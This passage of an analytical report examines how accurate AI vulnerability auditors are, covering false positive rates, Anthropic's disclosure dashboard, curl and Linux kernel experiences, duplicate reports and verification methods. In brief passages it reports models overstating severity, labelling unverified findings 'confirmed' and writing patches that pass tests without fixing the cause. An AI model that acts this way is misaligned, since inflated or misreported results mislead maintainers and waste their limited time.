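Most of the other tools produced many more false alarms. With GPT-5.4, the false discovery rate was 79% for IRIS and about 96% for INFERROI. CodeQL gave 6,345 warnings on the multimedia project gpac alone. Of these, 4,827 flagged missing checks for an empty result from functions that never return one in the way gpac uses them.

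Codex decided which warnings were real, including its own, which could have biased the results in its favour. The researchers checked 621 of its verdicts by hand and agreed with 94%. They sampled up to five real and five false warnings for each tool on each project, including all 44 of Codex's own. Live disclosure is a harder test of precision because outside experts and maintainers judge the reports.

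The two general agents, Codex and Claude Code, cost an average of $5.38 and $9.67 per project respectively, and each took about a quarter of an hour. Claude Code cost less per warning ($1.77 against $2.93) but more per warning judged real (about $8.30 against $3.70). Some specialised detectors cost much more. RepoAudit averaged $85 per project with GPT-5.4, and LLMDFA averaged $58 and 25 hours. These figures exclude the time people spend checking warnings.

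### What causes the false alarms

Li and colleagues sorted 5,896 false positives by their main cause. Two reviewers developed the categories from 355 warnings, and Codex then classified the rest. The researchers checked 425 of Codex's classifications and found that 88% were correct.

| Main cause | All tools (5,896) | Claude Code (103) |
|---|---|---|
| Treating harmless code as relevant to security | 63% | 42% |
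| Failing to follow the program across functions or files | 15% | 19% |
| Overlooking a safeguard, such as a check or clean-up step | 9% | 18% |
| Following a route that the program cannot take | 7% | 15% |
| Other causes | 6% | 6% |

The 63% in the top row is a poor guide to how general agents fail, because nearly a third of all false positives came from one detector, IRIS running on the older GPT-4. The sorting procedure also favoured this category, because reviewers checked for it first and assigned each warning to the first cause that applied, even if the tool had made other mistakes.

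More than half of Claude Code's false alarms had other causes, often a failure to check enough of the related code. In one case, it reported a memory leak in Linux because a function could stop early without releasing the memory it had reserved, but the calling function released that memory.

Another false alarm involved the text editor Vim, which has two versions of a function for removing a scroll bar, one for Windows and one for the Haiku operating system. A model matched one call to the Haiku version and the next call to the Windows version. No single build of Vim contains both, so the supposed flaw could never occur. Building and running the program would expose many such mistakes.

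### Raising recall by flagging more code

An auditor can always raise its recall by reporting more. If it flagged every piece of code, it would miss nothing, but its reports would be useless.

MultiVer (Rajan, 2026) comes close to this extreme. Four agents examine each piece of Python code for security, correctness, performance and style, with Claude Opus 4.5 doing the more difficult analysis. The system flags the code if either the security or the correctness agent raises a concern. Its recall was 82.7%, slightly above the 81.3% of GPT-3.5 after extra training on labelled examples, but its precision was 48.8%, against 63.9% for GPT-3.5. The GPT-3.5 results come from earlier work and may cover a slightly different set of samples.

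The test contained 100 vulnerable samples and 102 fixed versions. Flagging every sample would have given 100% recall and 49.5% precision, and MultiVer scored lower on both. It flagged 168 samples, and a reviewer who skipped the other 34 would have missed 18 vulnerable ones.

Changing MultiVer's settings made it more or less cautious without making it much better at telling vulnerable code from fixed code:

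| Setting | Vulnerable samples flagged | Fixed samples flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Either agent can flag the code | 82.7% | 85.0% |
| Same rule, without similar examples to consult | 92.0% | 94.1% |
| Weighted vote of all four agents | 37.7% | 35.3% |

Rajan reports that the full system's recall was 17 percentage points higher than the security agent's alone. But when a single agent is enough to flag a sample, adding agents can never reduce the number of flagged samples, and even an agent that flagged samples at random would tend to increase recall. The same applies to a swarm that accepts every member's findings. A higher number of findings is an improvement only if the extra ones are correct often enough to justify checking them.

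Rajan argues that false alarms are worth accepting in security because a missed flaw may lead to a breach, while a false alarm takes only an engineer's time. That justifies some false alarms, but it doesn't support using MultiVer here. If missed flaws matter that much, the engineer should read all 202 samples. MultiVer also costs $0.46 and takes 55 seconds per sample.

The fixed samples make this test unusually hard because they often differ from the vulnerable ones by a single added check and still contain the dangerous operation. According to Rajan, the model flagged the operation without recognising that the check made it safe. Ordinary code with no dangerous operation should cause fewer false alarms.

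In another respect, the test is too easy, because half of its samples are vulnerable. If *b* is the share of code that is vulnerable, *r* is recall and *f* is the share of safe code that the auditor flags, then precision is

*rb* ÷ (*rb* + *f*(1 − *b*)).

The figures imply that, on an evenly balanced test, GPT-3.5 flagged about 46% of the fixed samples as vulnerable. At the same rates, its precision would fall from 64% to about 2% on code where one piece in 100 is vulnerable. Precision on a balanced test therefore doesn't show how many false reports a maintainer would get from a scan of a whole project.

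### Newer models

Newer models outperform those in the older studies. Anthropic repeated its blind code review with nine models on the same 21 logic bugs. Claude Sonnet 4.5 found one, Claude Opus 4.5 found five and Claude Mythos 5.2 found 15, compared with 11 for Mythos 5. MultiVer used Opus 4.5, so its results are weak evidence of what current models can do. The agents in the study of 265 flaws used GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 4.6, which are also several releases old.

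Broader tests gave similar results. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that both models match or exceed Mythos 5 across the company's internal cybersecurity tests. Mythos 5.1 also substantially outperforms Claude Opus 5 on almost all the tests in the document.

Some of the improvement on the 21 bugs could come from memory, since newer models generally have more recent training data, which may include more of the patches. Memory is unlikely to explain all of the improvement, because many of the bugs could have been public before any of the models finished training.

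The strongest scores also come from models that few people can use directly. As of September 2026, Anthropic gave only vetted users direct access to Mythos 5.1. Fable 5.1, the public version of the same model, has stricter safeguards that allow it to search source code for vulnerabilities but sometimes block harmless requests, which could interrupt an audit.

A better model does not always help an auditor find more known flaws. When Li and colleagues replaced GPT-4 with GPT-5.4 in IRIS, the tool found 33 of the 105 known flaws it could look for, down from 43. Its warnings on current Java projects fell from 2,789 to 268, and its false discovery rate fell from 98% to 79%. The newer model made IRIS more selective, but the tool's fixed sequence of steps still limited what it could find.

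## How many reported flaws are real, and how serious they are

Someone has to check each of an auditor's new findings to learn how many are real. Anthropic has hired six outside security firms to check some of the flaws its models report in open-source software, and it publishes the totals on a dashboard.

### From 37,966 candidates to 629 patches

The dashboard for November 2, 2026 covers a year of findings by Claude Mythos Preview and other Claude models.

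| Stage | Findings | What the number shows |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 37,966 | A model reported a distinct crash or suspected flaw |
| Outside firms reviewed | 6,376 | A security firm tried to reproduce the finding |
| Outside firms confirmed | 6,009 | The firm judged the flaw real, even if it was a duplicate or unlikely to get a fix |
| Reported after a firm's review | 1,862 | The maintainer received a report that a firm had checked |
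| Reported directly | 3,225 | The maintainer received a report without that check |
| Total reported | 5,087 | The sum of the two rows above, across 680 projects |
| Maintainer acknowledged | 3,635 | The maintainer responded |
| Maintainer patched | 629 | The maintainer released a fix |

The firms' review, in which they also rate each flaw's severity, is the strongest check before a report reaches a maintainer. Anthropic acknowledges that the firms can still be wrong in either direction.

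An acknowledgement is much weaker evidence that a flaw is real. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines it as any response to the report, so a maintainer's reply rejecting the finding also counts.

A patch is better evidence, because it shows that a developer thought the problem was worth fixing. Anthropic calls the number of patches a more reliable measure of impact than the number of confirmed flaws, although that number lags because patches take time. Even a patch doesn't prove the problem was a security flaw, since maintainers also fix ordinary bugs.

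The dashboard also counts 733 advisories. This is more than the number of patches because it counts a flaw's CVE record and GitHub advisory separately and includes identifiers for flaws that have no fix yet.

Not every finding went through every stage in the table. The 3,225 direct reports skipped the firms' review, and more than 4,000 confirmed findings are missing from the reported total. Anthropic says it has not yet reported many confirmed bugs because it lacks the capacity, and some of the missing findings may be duplicates. As a result, only 37% of the reports maintainers received had gone through a firm's review.

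### Testing the 94.2%

Of the 6,376 candidates the firms have reviewed, 6,009 were confirmed, a true positive rate of 94.2%. With so many reviews, chance alone would move that figure by less than one percentage point. The larger uncertainty is that the firms have reviewed only 17% of the candidates. The precision of the whole list would be 94% if the 31,590 unreviewed candidates are real at the same rate, but 57% if only half of them are.

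The 94.2% may not be a good estimate for the whole list, because the reviewed findings seem to be strongly tilted towards flaws of high and critical severity rather than picked at random. Anthropic has not published how it picks findings for review, but it says it gives priority to reporting such flaws. In May 2026, Claude rated 27% of all candidates high or critical. Among the 1,868 firm-reviewed findings whose ratings the dashboard compares, the share is 77%. The two figures are months apart, and the 1,868 are only part of what the firms have reviewed, but the gap is too large to suggest a representative sample.

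The type of flaw may also affect the 94.2% figure. Of the 95 CVE records listed on the dashboard, 65 describe programs that read or write memory outside the permitted area or use memory they have already released. If the reviewed findings have a similar mix, that figure mostly reflects flaws that a crash detector can help confirm.

The 94.2% rate also includes duplicates and bugs that the maintainer is unlikely to fix. The share of reviewed findings that were useful to a maintainer must therefore be lower, but the dashboard's headline figures do not show how much lower because they do not separate these findings from new flaws that need a fix.

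The confirmation rate has risen, but better findings cannot be the whole reason. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (2026) gives the totals for August 26, when the firms had reviewed 5,008 findings and confirmed 4,576, or 91.4%. By November 2, the number reviewed had grown by 1,368 and the number confirmed by 1,433. New reviews alone cannot explain the difference of 65, even if every newly reviewed finding was real. The firms may have changed earlier verdicts, or Anthropic may have removed some rejected findings from the count. Anthropic's notes on changes between updates do not explain the difference.

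### VulnCheck's criticism of the ledger

Alongside the dashboard, Anthropic publishes a ledger of findings that it has reported or plans to report. Each entry starts as a hash, a digital fingerprint of the finding's details. When Anthropic publishes the details, anyone can recompute the hash and check that it matches the entry. A match shows that the details have not changed since the entry was posted, but it does not show that the flaw is real.

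In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, written for the security company VulnCheck, Garrity (2026) compared the ledger with Anthropic's claims. The ledger then had 2,736 entries, including 202 marked as fixed, 245 as withdrawn and two as duplicates. Garrity questioned the true positive rate, then 91.4%, because the ledger had more withdrawn and duplicate entries than fixed ones.

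The imbalance has since grown. According to EconoTimes, the November 2 ledger listed 217 entries as fixed, 419 as withdrawn and 1,654 as duplicates.

These numbers are weak evidence that the findings were false. Anthropic withdraws an entry when it retracts a finding, but also when the finding duplicates a known issue or when an edit to the details changes the fingerprint, which creates a new entry. Anthropic counts duplicates as true positives, and a flaw that has no fix yet can still be real. Garrity's comparison is better evidence that a high true positive rate can go with few new, repaired flaws.

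Garrity also found totals that did not agree. The dashboard showed 421 patched findings, while the ledger showed 202 as fixed. The main ledger contained 82 CVE records and 77 GitHub advisories, but the separate CVE and advisory lists contained 70 and 49. The gap in patched findings has since widened, with 629 on the dashboard and 217 marked as fixed in the ledger. Anthropic hides most of an entry's details until its disclosure window closes, and it may also wait until then to mark the entry as fixed, which could explain the gap. Outsiders cannot trace the 629 patches to individual ledger entries.

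In another 18 cases, the maintainer had patched the flaw before Anthropic reported it. Such findings can be true positives, but the reports came too late to help. Garrity expects this to happen more often as unreported findings age.

VulnCheck sells data and tools that help companies decide which vulnerabilities to deal with first, so it benefits when people believe raw AI findings need more sorting. Anthropic sells the models that produced the findings. Garrity's counts come from a public ledger that anyone can check, so VulnCheck's interest matters more for the interpretation than for the numbers.

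### Why so few flaws have patches

Maintainers have patched 12% of the flaws that Anthropic has reported. The share was similarly low in May, when they had patched 75 of the 530 high- and critical-severity flaws reported to them. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) gave three reasons for this.

The first reason was that many reports were recent, and Anthropic normally gave maintainers 90 days before it published a flaw. The second was that Anthropic probably missed some patches. When a maintainer released a fix without an advisory, Anthropic had to find it by scanning for patches with Claude. The third was that maintainers had too much work, and some had asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly.

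Timing explains less now than it did in May. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) acknowledges that some high- and critical-severity flaws have passed the 90-day deadline without public disclosure. Anthropic gave the maintainers of the affected software another 30 days. For flaws it reports from January 2027, Anthropic will normally allow 30 days for high- or critical-severity flaws and 45 days for others.

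Anthropic also reported in May that high- and critical-severity flaws took an average of two weeks to patch. That average understates the repair time if it covers only patched flaws, because it leaves out the ones that have been waiting longest.

The low number of patches is therefore better evidence about maintainers' capacity than about precision. Unpatched reports could be real flaws that nobody has had time to fix or weak reports that nobody thinks are worth fixing, and the dashboard does not separate the two.

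### Reports that skip the firms' review

The 94.2% does not cover the 3,225 direct reports, so they need separate evidence. Anthropic sends some of them because maintainers ask for unsorted findings, and warns that they may contain false positives. The direct reports also differ from the reviewed findings in severity. As of May, Claude had rated only 175 of the 1,129 direct reports (16%) high or critical.

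Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) introduced OSS Scanner, which scans enrolled projects and sends the findings straight to their maintainers. Anthropic created it because people could not validate findings as fast as the models produced them. Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* (2026) says the service is for projects that can already keep up with verified reports of serious flaws.

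Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers*, reports that in an early test of the scanner, professional security testers checked 97 findings of high or critical severity from 48 projects. They judged 85 good enough to disclose under Anthropic's usual criteria, 11 real but duplicates, and one invalid. So 99% of the findings were real, and 88% were both real and new.

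Some maintainers are also positive. Pogorelec quotes Anton Arapov of the OpenSSL Corporation, which works on a widely used encryption library, who said Anthropic's reports, including raw model output, were "as good and sometimes better than what we get from people". Arapov particularly valued reports with a working demonstration, because an engineer could verify them straight away. Cloudflare used Mythos Preview on its own systems and found 2,000 bugs. It told Anthropic that the false positive rate was better than human testers', but Anthropic does not give the rate.

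The scanner rated all 97 findings as serious, so they provide little evidence about findings rated medium or low, which make up most of the direct reports counted in May.

### Five findings in curl, then 45

The curl maintainers have published two detailed checks of Anthropic's findings. In the first, from May, they accepted only one of the five flaws Mythos had marked as confirmed.

Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead developer, found it amusing that an AI system called its own findings "confirmed". According to the scan's notes in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability*, this meant that the model had reread the source code before recording each finding, a check that could not settle whether a documented shortcoming was a flaw.

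Five findings are too few to estimate precision, and the same scan did better on ordinary bugs, describing about twenty with barely any false positives. Stenberg concluded that the excitement about Mythos was mainly marketing, since the model did not seem much better than the AI tools the curl project had already used. He still considered AI tools in general far better at finding flaws than traditional code analysers.

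Stenberg's *curl on OSS-Scanner* (2026) describes a second, larger check of 45 claimed vulnerabilities that Anthropic's service sent to curl on November 5, 2026. The scanner rated one medium and 44 low.

| curl maintainers' verdict | Findings | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability | 5 | 11% |
| Ordinary bug | 36 | 80% |
| Not a bug | 3 | 7% |
| Completely wrong | 1 | 2% |

In the last case, the scanner reported a vulnerability in correct code, and its proposed patch would have introduced that vulnerability.

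The precision of this scan is 11% if only vulnerabilities count as true positives, and 91% if any real bug counts. A security firm might have confirmed some of the 36 ordinary bugs, because Anthropic's definition includes real bugs outside a project's threat model. Anthropic's rate of more than 90% and curl's rate of 11% are therefore less contradictory than they look. Stenberg considers the reports high quality but "way too eager to call them vulnerabilities".

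The share of ordinary bugs in this scan, 80%, was also unusually high. Earlier in 2026, they made up about 43% of the vulnerability reports that curl received. One reason for the difference is that curl has raised its standard for a low-severity vulnerability and now more often treats very unlikely problems as ordinary bugs. This change could affect nearly all of the scan's findings, because 44 of the 45 were rated low.

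Another reason is that curl has fewer flaws left to find, which lowers precision even if the auditor is just as good. In the eight to ten months up to May, AI tools had led to 200 to 300 bug fixes, on top of years of conventional testing. Most AI infrastructure is younger than curl, so an auditor may find more flaws there.

The results from curl and from the 97 serious findings suggest that precision depends heavily on the severity an auditor claims. Testers judged nearly all the serious findings real, while curl's maintainers accepted the one finding rated medium as a vulnerability but only four of the 44 rated low. Claude rated nearly three-quarters of all candidates medium or low in May, so the unreviewed candidates probably include many real bugs that maintainers would not call vulnerabilities.

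A short list of findings may also leave out many flaws. After Mythos reported a single vulnerability in curl, a community effort found 18 more, which the project fixed in one release. SecurityWeek's *25-Year-Old Vulnerability Patched in Curl* reports that four were of medium severity and 14 of low severity, and that one had been in the code for 25 years.

### How often the severity is wrong

In May, Anthropic published results for 1,752 findings in open-source software that Mythos Preview had rated high or critical severity. Outside firms had reassessed nearly all of them, and Anthropic had reassessed the rest.

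| Result of the reassessment | Findings | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Real, and still high or critical | 1,094 | 62.4% |
| Real, but medium or low | 493 | 28.1% |
| Not real | 165 | 9.4% |

Inflated severity was three times as common as false positives. A maintainer who received 100 of these reports unreviewed would find about 62 serious flaws, 28 lesser ones and nine false alarms.

Anthropic used the 62.4% to estimate how many serious flaws Mythos Preview had found. The model had rated 6,202 candidates high or critical, and nearly 3,900 of them would be serious if the unreviewed ones held up as well as the reviewed ones. This estimate is safer than applying the 94.2% to all candidates, because the model had given the reviewed and unreviewed findings similar severity ratings. But it leaves out serious flaws that the model rated too low, and the reviewed findings could still be better than average.

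Ratings by maintainers show a larger gap. Among the ledger entries in Garrity that both Claude and the maintainer had rated, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, and maintainers only 51.3%. Even if Claude agreed with every high or critical rating from maintainers, they would have put only 56% of the flaws that Claude rated high or critical in that range.

Maintainers usually publish their ratings in an advisory, so this comparison mostly covers flaws they accepted and dealt with. It leaves out findings they rejected, such as curl's 36 ordinary bugs. Counting those as overrated would widen the gap.

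The November dashboard suggests much better agreement. It compares Claude's first rating with the firm's rating for 1,868 findings:

| Claude's rating | Firm: critical | Firm: high | Firm: medium | Firm: low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | 170 | 110 | 8 | 14 |
| High | 14 | 1,079 | 23 | 12 |
| Medium | 2 | 33 | 367 | 2 |
| Low | 3 | 0 | 4 | 27 |

Claude and the firms gave the same severity rating to 88% of the findings. Where they differed, the firms downgraded 169 findings and upgraded 56. Claude was least reliable when it rated a flaw critical. The firms agreed in only 56% of those cases and rated most of the others high.

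In this table, 96% of the findings that Claude rated high or critical stayed in that range. In May, the figure for confirmed flaws was 69%. Claude may have become better at judging severity, but much of the difference probably comes from which findings the table includes. It covers only findings on the ledger, which Anthropic has reported or plans to report, and Anthropic prioritizes serious ones. A flaw that a firm downgrades to medium or low is therefore less likely to appear.

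The numbers support this explanation. By May, reviewers had already downgraded 493 confirmed flaws from high or critical to medium or low. The November table, which covers the whole year, contains only 57 such cases. Unless reviewers later reversed hundreds of their ratings, most of the downgraded flaws are missing from it. The 88% agreement rate therefore leaves out many of the cases where the ratings disagreed. The May result is the better guide for a team reading raw findings from an auditor.

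### Why the ratings differ

Anthropic's main explanation is that Claude rates a flaw without knowing the project's own rules. Claude rates the flaw when first analysing it, before anyone has asked the maintainer, and one project may rate as critical a flaw that another rates as low. Anthropic says the firms' ratings tend to be lower because the firms take these rules into account.

An agent finds that any user of the hypothetical model server can delete a stored model, and it rates the flaw critical. The maintainer might rate it medium or low, because the documentation tells people to run the server on a private network that only a few trusted colleagues can reach, and a deleted model can be restored from a backup within minutes. Both read the code correctly, but the agent assumed a worse situation than the one the project was designed for.

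Outside readers cannot check how often this explains the difference. Security teams commonly rate flaws with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which calculates a score from separate judgements, such as whether an attacker needs an account and how much damage would follow. Garrity points out in *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* that the ledger gives only the final ratings. Without the separate judgements, they cannot tell whether Claude tends to overestimate the damage, underestimate what an attacker needs, or use a different scale from the maintainer.

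Garrity also suspects that the model judges severity generically, and that instructions from an expert in rating severity could improve its ratings. OSS Scanner allows something similar. According to Pogorelec, maintainers can tell it which inputs an attacker might control and how the project rates severity. A fair test would have the scanner rate the same findings with and without this guidance, then compare both sets of ratings with the maintainer's.

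## Duplicate reports and the overlap between auditors

A report can describe a real flaw and rate it correctly but be useless because the maintainer already knows about the flaw. These duplicates arise in three ways, and each distorts a different number.

| How the duplicate arises | Example | What it inflates |
|---|---|---|
| One auditor reports a flaw twice | Two agents in one audit report the same missing permission check | The auditor's own total |
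| Different people find the same flaw | Two researchers scan the same model server with similar tools | Any total that adds their findings together |
| The maintainer already knew of the flaw or had patched it | An agent scans last month's version of the code | The number of new flaws |

Suppose ten researchers each report the same five flaws in the model server. Each can truthfully claim to have found five flaws, but the maintainer receives 50 reports. Duplicates also make the repair rate look lower than it is. If the maintainer fixes all five flaws with one patch each, dividing patches by reports gives a repair rate of only 10%.

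### One cause behind different symptoms

Duplicates can be hard to spot because one mistake in the code may have several effects. For example, a model server might have a single function for checking permissions that wrongly treats some ordinary users as administrators. One agent might report that these users can delete models, and another that they can read other people's requests. The two reports would name different files and kinds of harm, but correcting the one function would fix both.

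The developers might instead add one check to the delete page and another to the page that shows requests. The faulty function would remain, and the next auditor could reach it by another route and report what looks like a new flaw. AI-written patches often have this weakness. In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet had two models write patches for six serious published flaws. The models often closed only some of the vulnerable routes, or added checks that passed the tests without removing the cause.

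A checker can also merge reports that should stay separate. Two different mistakes can crash a program at the same line, and if the checker treats them as one flaw, the maintainer may fix one and never learn about the other.

### Anthropic's corrected totals

In autumn 2026, Anthropic discovered that it had reported many flaws more than once. Its November 2 dashboard showed fewer total reports to maintainers than the October 2 dashboard, fewer reports that maintainers had acknowledged, and fewer reports sent directly without an outside firm's review. Anthropic explained that it had stopped counting the duplicates and some findings that it had withdrawn.

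These totals normally grow as Anthropic sends more reports, so the correction probably removed more reports than the drop in the totals. The ledger marks 1,654 entries as duplicates, which gives some idea of the scale, although some of them may never have reached a maintainer.

Anthropic uses "duplicate" in two ways. In the ledger, it means a finding describes the same bug as another Anthropic finding. As a verdict on a finding, it means the issue was already known or someone had reported it separately. Even the corrected total of reports may still contain unnoticed repeats.

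### The Linux kernel's security list

Willy Tarreau helps handle the security reports that Linux kernel developers receive on a private mailing list. In a comment quoted by Willison (2026), he said the list received two or three reports a week about two years earlier, then about ten a week, and then five to ten a day from the start of 2026. He said most of the recent reports were correct, but every day the team now saw two people report the same bug, which was new to it.

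Duplicate reports continued into May. On May 6, Tarreau (2026) wrote in *Documentation*, a discussion of the kernel's reporting rules, that the team had received up to three reports of the same issue within two days. On May 8, Tarreau estimated that about one duplicate had arrived each day over the previous week.

On May 17, Linus Torvalds, the kernel's creator, publicly called the list "almost entirely unmanageable" because different people were finding the same things with the same tools, according to Help Net Security's *AI is drowning software maintainers in junk security reports*. Developers were also spending time telling people that a bug had been fixed a week or a month earlier, according to the announcement reproduced in *Kernel prepatch 7.1-rc4*.

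Duplicates seem a more moderate problem from Tarreau's figures than from Torvalds's words. One duplicate a day among five to ten reports is a rate of 10% to 20%. This estimate is rough because the volume figure is about a month older than the duplicate figure, and because the estimate may leave out reports of bugs that developers had already fixed.

The kernel project responded by telling reporters to treat any bug they find with AI as public. *Ignore Linux Kernel Maintainers for 7 Days, Face Consequences* (Rudra, 2026) describes the rules as of December. Reporters post the fix on a public list but send the code that triggers the bug to the maintainers privately. The project's reasoning is that several researchers tend to find such bugs within a day, so attackers may have them too, and secrecy only delays the fix. Publishing the fix may also reduce duplicates, since the next researcher can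 see that a fix exists.

One participant in the May discussion objected that early publication draws attention to bugs that few people know about. Tarreau replied by describing a test in which a model on a local machine was asked to search the kernel's networking code for one class of bug. Without any hints, the model found a bug that had recently become public. Tarreau acknowledged that skill with the tools, and luck even more, can still lead someone to a bug that nobody else has found.

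ROI AI (2026) doubted that duplicates were common. In *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, posted to oss-security, a public mailing list about open-source software security, it wrote that it had seen "little evidence" of them. It had sent about a dozen reports to one major project, and nobody had yet called any of them invalid or duplicate.

This experience is compatible with the kernel's. If 10% to 20% of reports are duplicates, someone who sends 12 has between a 7% and a 28% chance of sending no duplicates. The project may also not have finished checking. Maintainers are in a better position to judge, because a reporter can't see what others have sent privately.

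ROI AI also argued that duplicates help maintainers decide what to fix first. Tarreau's reasoning partly supports this, since an attacker could probably find a bug that several other people have found. But the number of reports measures how easy a flaw is to find, and a minor flaw can be very easy to find.

### Three models and 121 issues

In November 2026, the security company Echo published a study in which different models searching the same code found very different sets of bugs. It tested Claude Mythos 5.1, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM-5.3, a Z.ai model that anyone can download. *Three AI Models Scanned the Same Code. Their Bug Lists Barely Overlapped* (Smith, 2026) gives details from an interview with Yuval Saggie, a researcher at Echo. Each model searched three popular open-source projects (two Maven libraries and one npm package) once, using the same harness. All three projects read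 untrusted data.

*AI vulnerability models find almost no common flaws* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that three models produced 446 potential findings. Echo cut these to 121 distinct issues by removing repeats, false positives, documented behaviour and problems an attacker could not reach. Of the 121 issues, 100 were found by only one model, 20 by two models and one by all three.

| Model | Cost of the search | Result |
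|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | about $303 | Most findings to pass validation overall |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | about $30 | Led on one of the three projects |
| GLM-5.3 | about $22 | Found validated issues that both other models missed |

Models can miss different flaws. For example, Mythos found one in the npm package that GLM-5.3 and GPT-5.6 Sol missed. GLM-5.3 never opened that part of the code, while GPT-5.6 Sol read it but was searching for another kind of attack.

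Agreement between the models was poor evidence that a finding was real. According to Echo's press release on IT Business Net, all three models had eight findings in common before filtering, and filtering removed seven of them. Maintainers should be careful about trusting a report just because several models agree on it.

The models' severity ratings also differed. GLM-5.3 rated one issue critical and Mythos rated it high, while GPT-5.6 Sol dismissed it as documented behaviour. Echo's own validation rated it low.

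Altogether, the models rated 55 of the 121 issues high or critical. Echo tested all 55 with automated proofs of concept:

| Result of the test | Issues | Share of the 55 |
|---|---|---|
| Worked, and still serious | 31 | 56% |
| Worked, but did much less damage than the model had claimed | 11 | 20% |
| Did not work | 13 | 24% |

Echo's press release gives a success rate of 26%, or 31 of all 121 issues, including those that no model had called serious. Saggie told Smith that 56% is the fairer figure. That is close to the 62% of serious ratings that held up in Anthropic's reassessment in May, but it is based on only 55 findings, so the plausible range is about 43% to 69%.

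GLM-5.3 wrote the proofs of concept for all three models' findings, even though Echo considered it the least reliable of the three at judging what an attacker could exploit. Some of the 13 failures could therefore be real flaws that GLM-5.3 could not demonstrate. The 66 issues rated medium or low did not get this test, so only 42 of the 121 had a working demonstration.

Echo sells a product that runs several models to look for vulnerabilities, so it benefits if customers believe one model is not enough. It has not named the three projects because it is still disclosing the flaws to their maintainers, so outsiders cannot yet repeat the test.

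Other tests give some support to Echo's conclusion. SRLabs ran four models on two codebases and found that each was good at different classes of flaw. For example, one was strong at reasoning about a program's overall design, and another at tracing data through the code. The News International's *No single AI model wins at vulnerability detection* (2026) describes a comparison of 11 models by researchers with no product to sell, at the University of the Aegean and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. None of the models was reliably better than the rest across different types of code. This result is weaker support, because two models can have similar scores and still find the same flaws.

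### How duplication can be heavy when overlap is low

The kernel developers repeatedly receive reports of the same bugs, while Echo's three models rarely found the same one. The main reason for the difference is that more people are searching the kernel.

In Echo's study, a finding on one model's list had about a 16% chance of appearing on any other model's list. Suppose 20 people scan the same project, and each independently has a 16% chance of finding a particular flaw. Any two of their lists will look quite different, but at least two people will find the flaw about 85% of the time. On average, the maintainer will receive about three reports of it. A project as popular as the Linux kernel may have far more than 20 people scanning it.

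Many of those people also use the same model, which makes duplicates more likely. Tal, Kloos and colleagues at the security company Snyk (2026) measured how often models repeat their findings by giving them the same JavaScript code and prompt five times. They then compared the models' reports with those of Snyk's own scanner. Of the 158 distinct findings that matched the scanner's, 134 appeared in all five runs. Of the 161 that the scanner had not reported, only 22 appeared in all five runs, and 80 appeared in just one.

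Many people will report the flaws that turn up almost every time, while two lists will differ on those that turn up only occasionally. Even among the 161 less stable findings, the published counts imply that a finding from one run had a 45% to 67% chance of appearing in another run of the same model, well above the 16% between Echo's models. The code and harness were different, but the gap suggests that the choice of model matters as well as luck. The search method may matter too, since the swarm and the independent agents in Anthropic's 45-agent experiment shared only 12 findings despite running on the same model.

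An auditor can make use of this variation by combining several searches. PentesterLab (2026) describes a test by the security company Aikido, which ran ten models three times each on 32 recently disclosed flaws. For most models, the three runs together found substantially more flaws than a single run. An auditor can also combine different models. In Echo's study, adding both of the cheaper models to Mythos raised the cost of searching by only 17%, though someone still has to check all the extra findings.

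### Estimating the missed flaws from the overlap

When two auditors search the same code and find mostly different flaws, both have probably missed a lot. Ecologists use the same idea to estimate the number of fish in a lake. They catch some fish, mark them and put them back, then count how many fish in a second catch have marks. If few do, the lake must hold many more fish than either catch.

For two auditors that find *a* and *b* flaws, with *m* in common, the estimated total is

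*ab* ÷ *m*.

Echo's overlap figures imply that the average model found about 48 issues and that the average pair of models shared about 7.7. If the three lists were equally long, the estimated total would be about 300 issues, and the three models together would have found about 40% of them.

Echo's figures fit this estimate closely. If there were 300 issues and each model independently found 16% of them, we would expect about 100 to be found by only one model, 19 or 20 by two and one by all three. The actual figures were 100, 20 and one.

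But a much lower total fits almost as well. If half of the 100 issues found by only one model were not real flaws, the estimated total would fall from about 300 to about 125, and the three models would have found 57% of the flaws. We cannot rule this out from Echo's figures, because most of the 121 issues had no working demonstration.

The calculation also assumes that the auditors' searches are independent. If the auditors all tend to find the same easy flaws, their findings will overlap more, and the estimate will be too low. If each specialises in a different kind of flaw, their findings will overlap less, and the estimate will be too high. SRLabs found signs of specialisation, and Snyk's results suggest that some flaws are easy to find repeatedly, so both errors may be present.

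A maintainer who receives mostly duplicate reports similarly cannot tell from them whether few flaws remain or everyone is using tools that find the same ones. A flaw that no current model can recognise will not appear on anyone's list, so it does not affect the overlap.

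## How a finding is verified

Auditors have several ways to check a candidate, and they differ greatly in strength. The table lists them roughly from weakest to strongest.

| Check | What it establishes | What can still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The same model reads the claim again | The model still accepts it | Any mistake the model tends to repeat |
| A reviewer tries to refute the claim | The reviewer found no convincing objection | An assumption the reviewer shares |
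| A different model reviews it | The claim convinced two models | Mistakes that both models make |
| A proof of concept reproduces it | The effect occurred in the test | The test may be faulty, or the effect harmless |
| A human expert checks it | A skilled person considers it real | The expert may not know the project's rules |
| The maintainer confirms it | The project considers it a flaw | The maintainer may misjudge the cause or severity |
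| A formal proof settles it | A stated property holds for every input covered | Anything outside that property or its assumptions |

The order isn't strict. A crash that anyone can reproduce may be better evidence than the opinion of an expert who has only read the code.

### Asking the same model again

A second reading can catch careless mistakes. An agent that overlooked a permission check in another file may find it the next time. The reviewer should preferably work in a new session. *Refute-or-Promote* (Agarwal, 2026), an account of a month-long search for flaws using AI agents, cites research by Song in which reviewers in a new session did better than those in the session that had produced the work. Extra rounds of review made the results worse.

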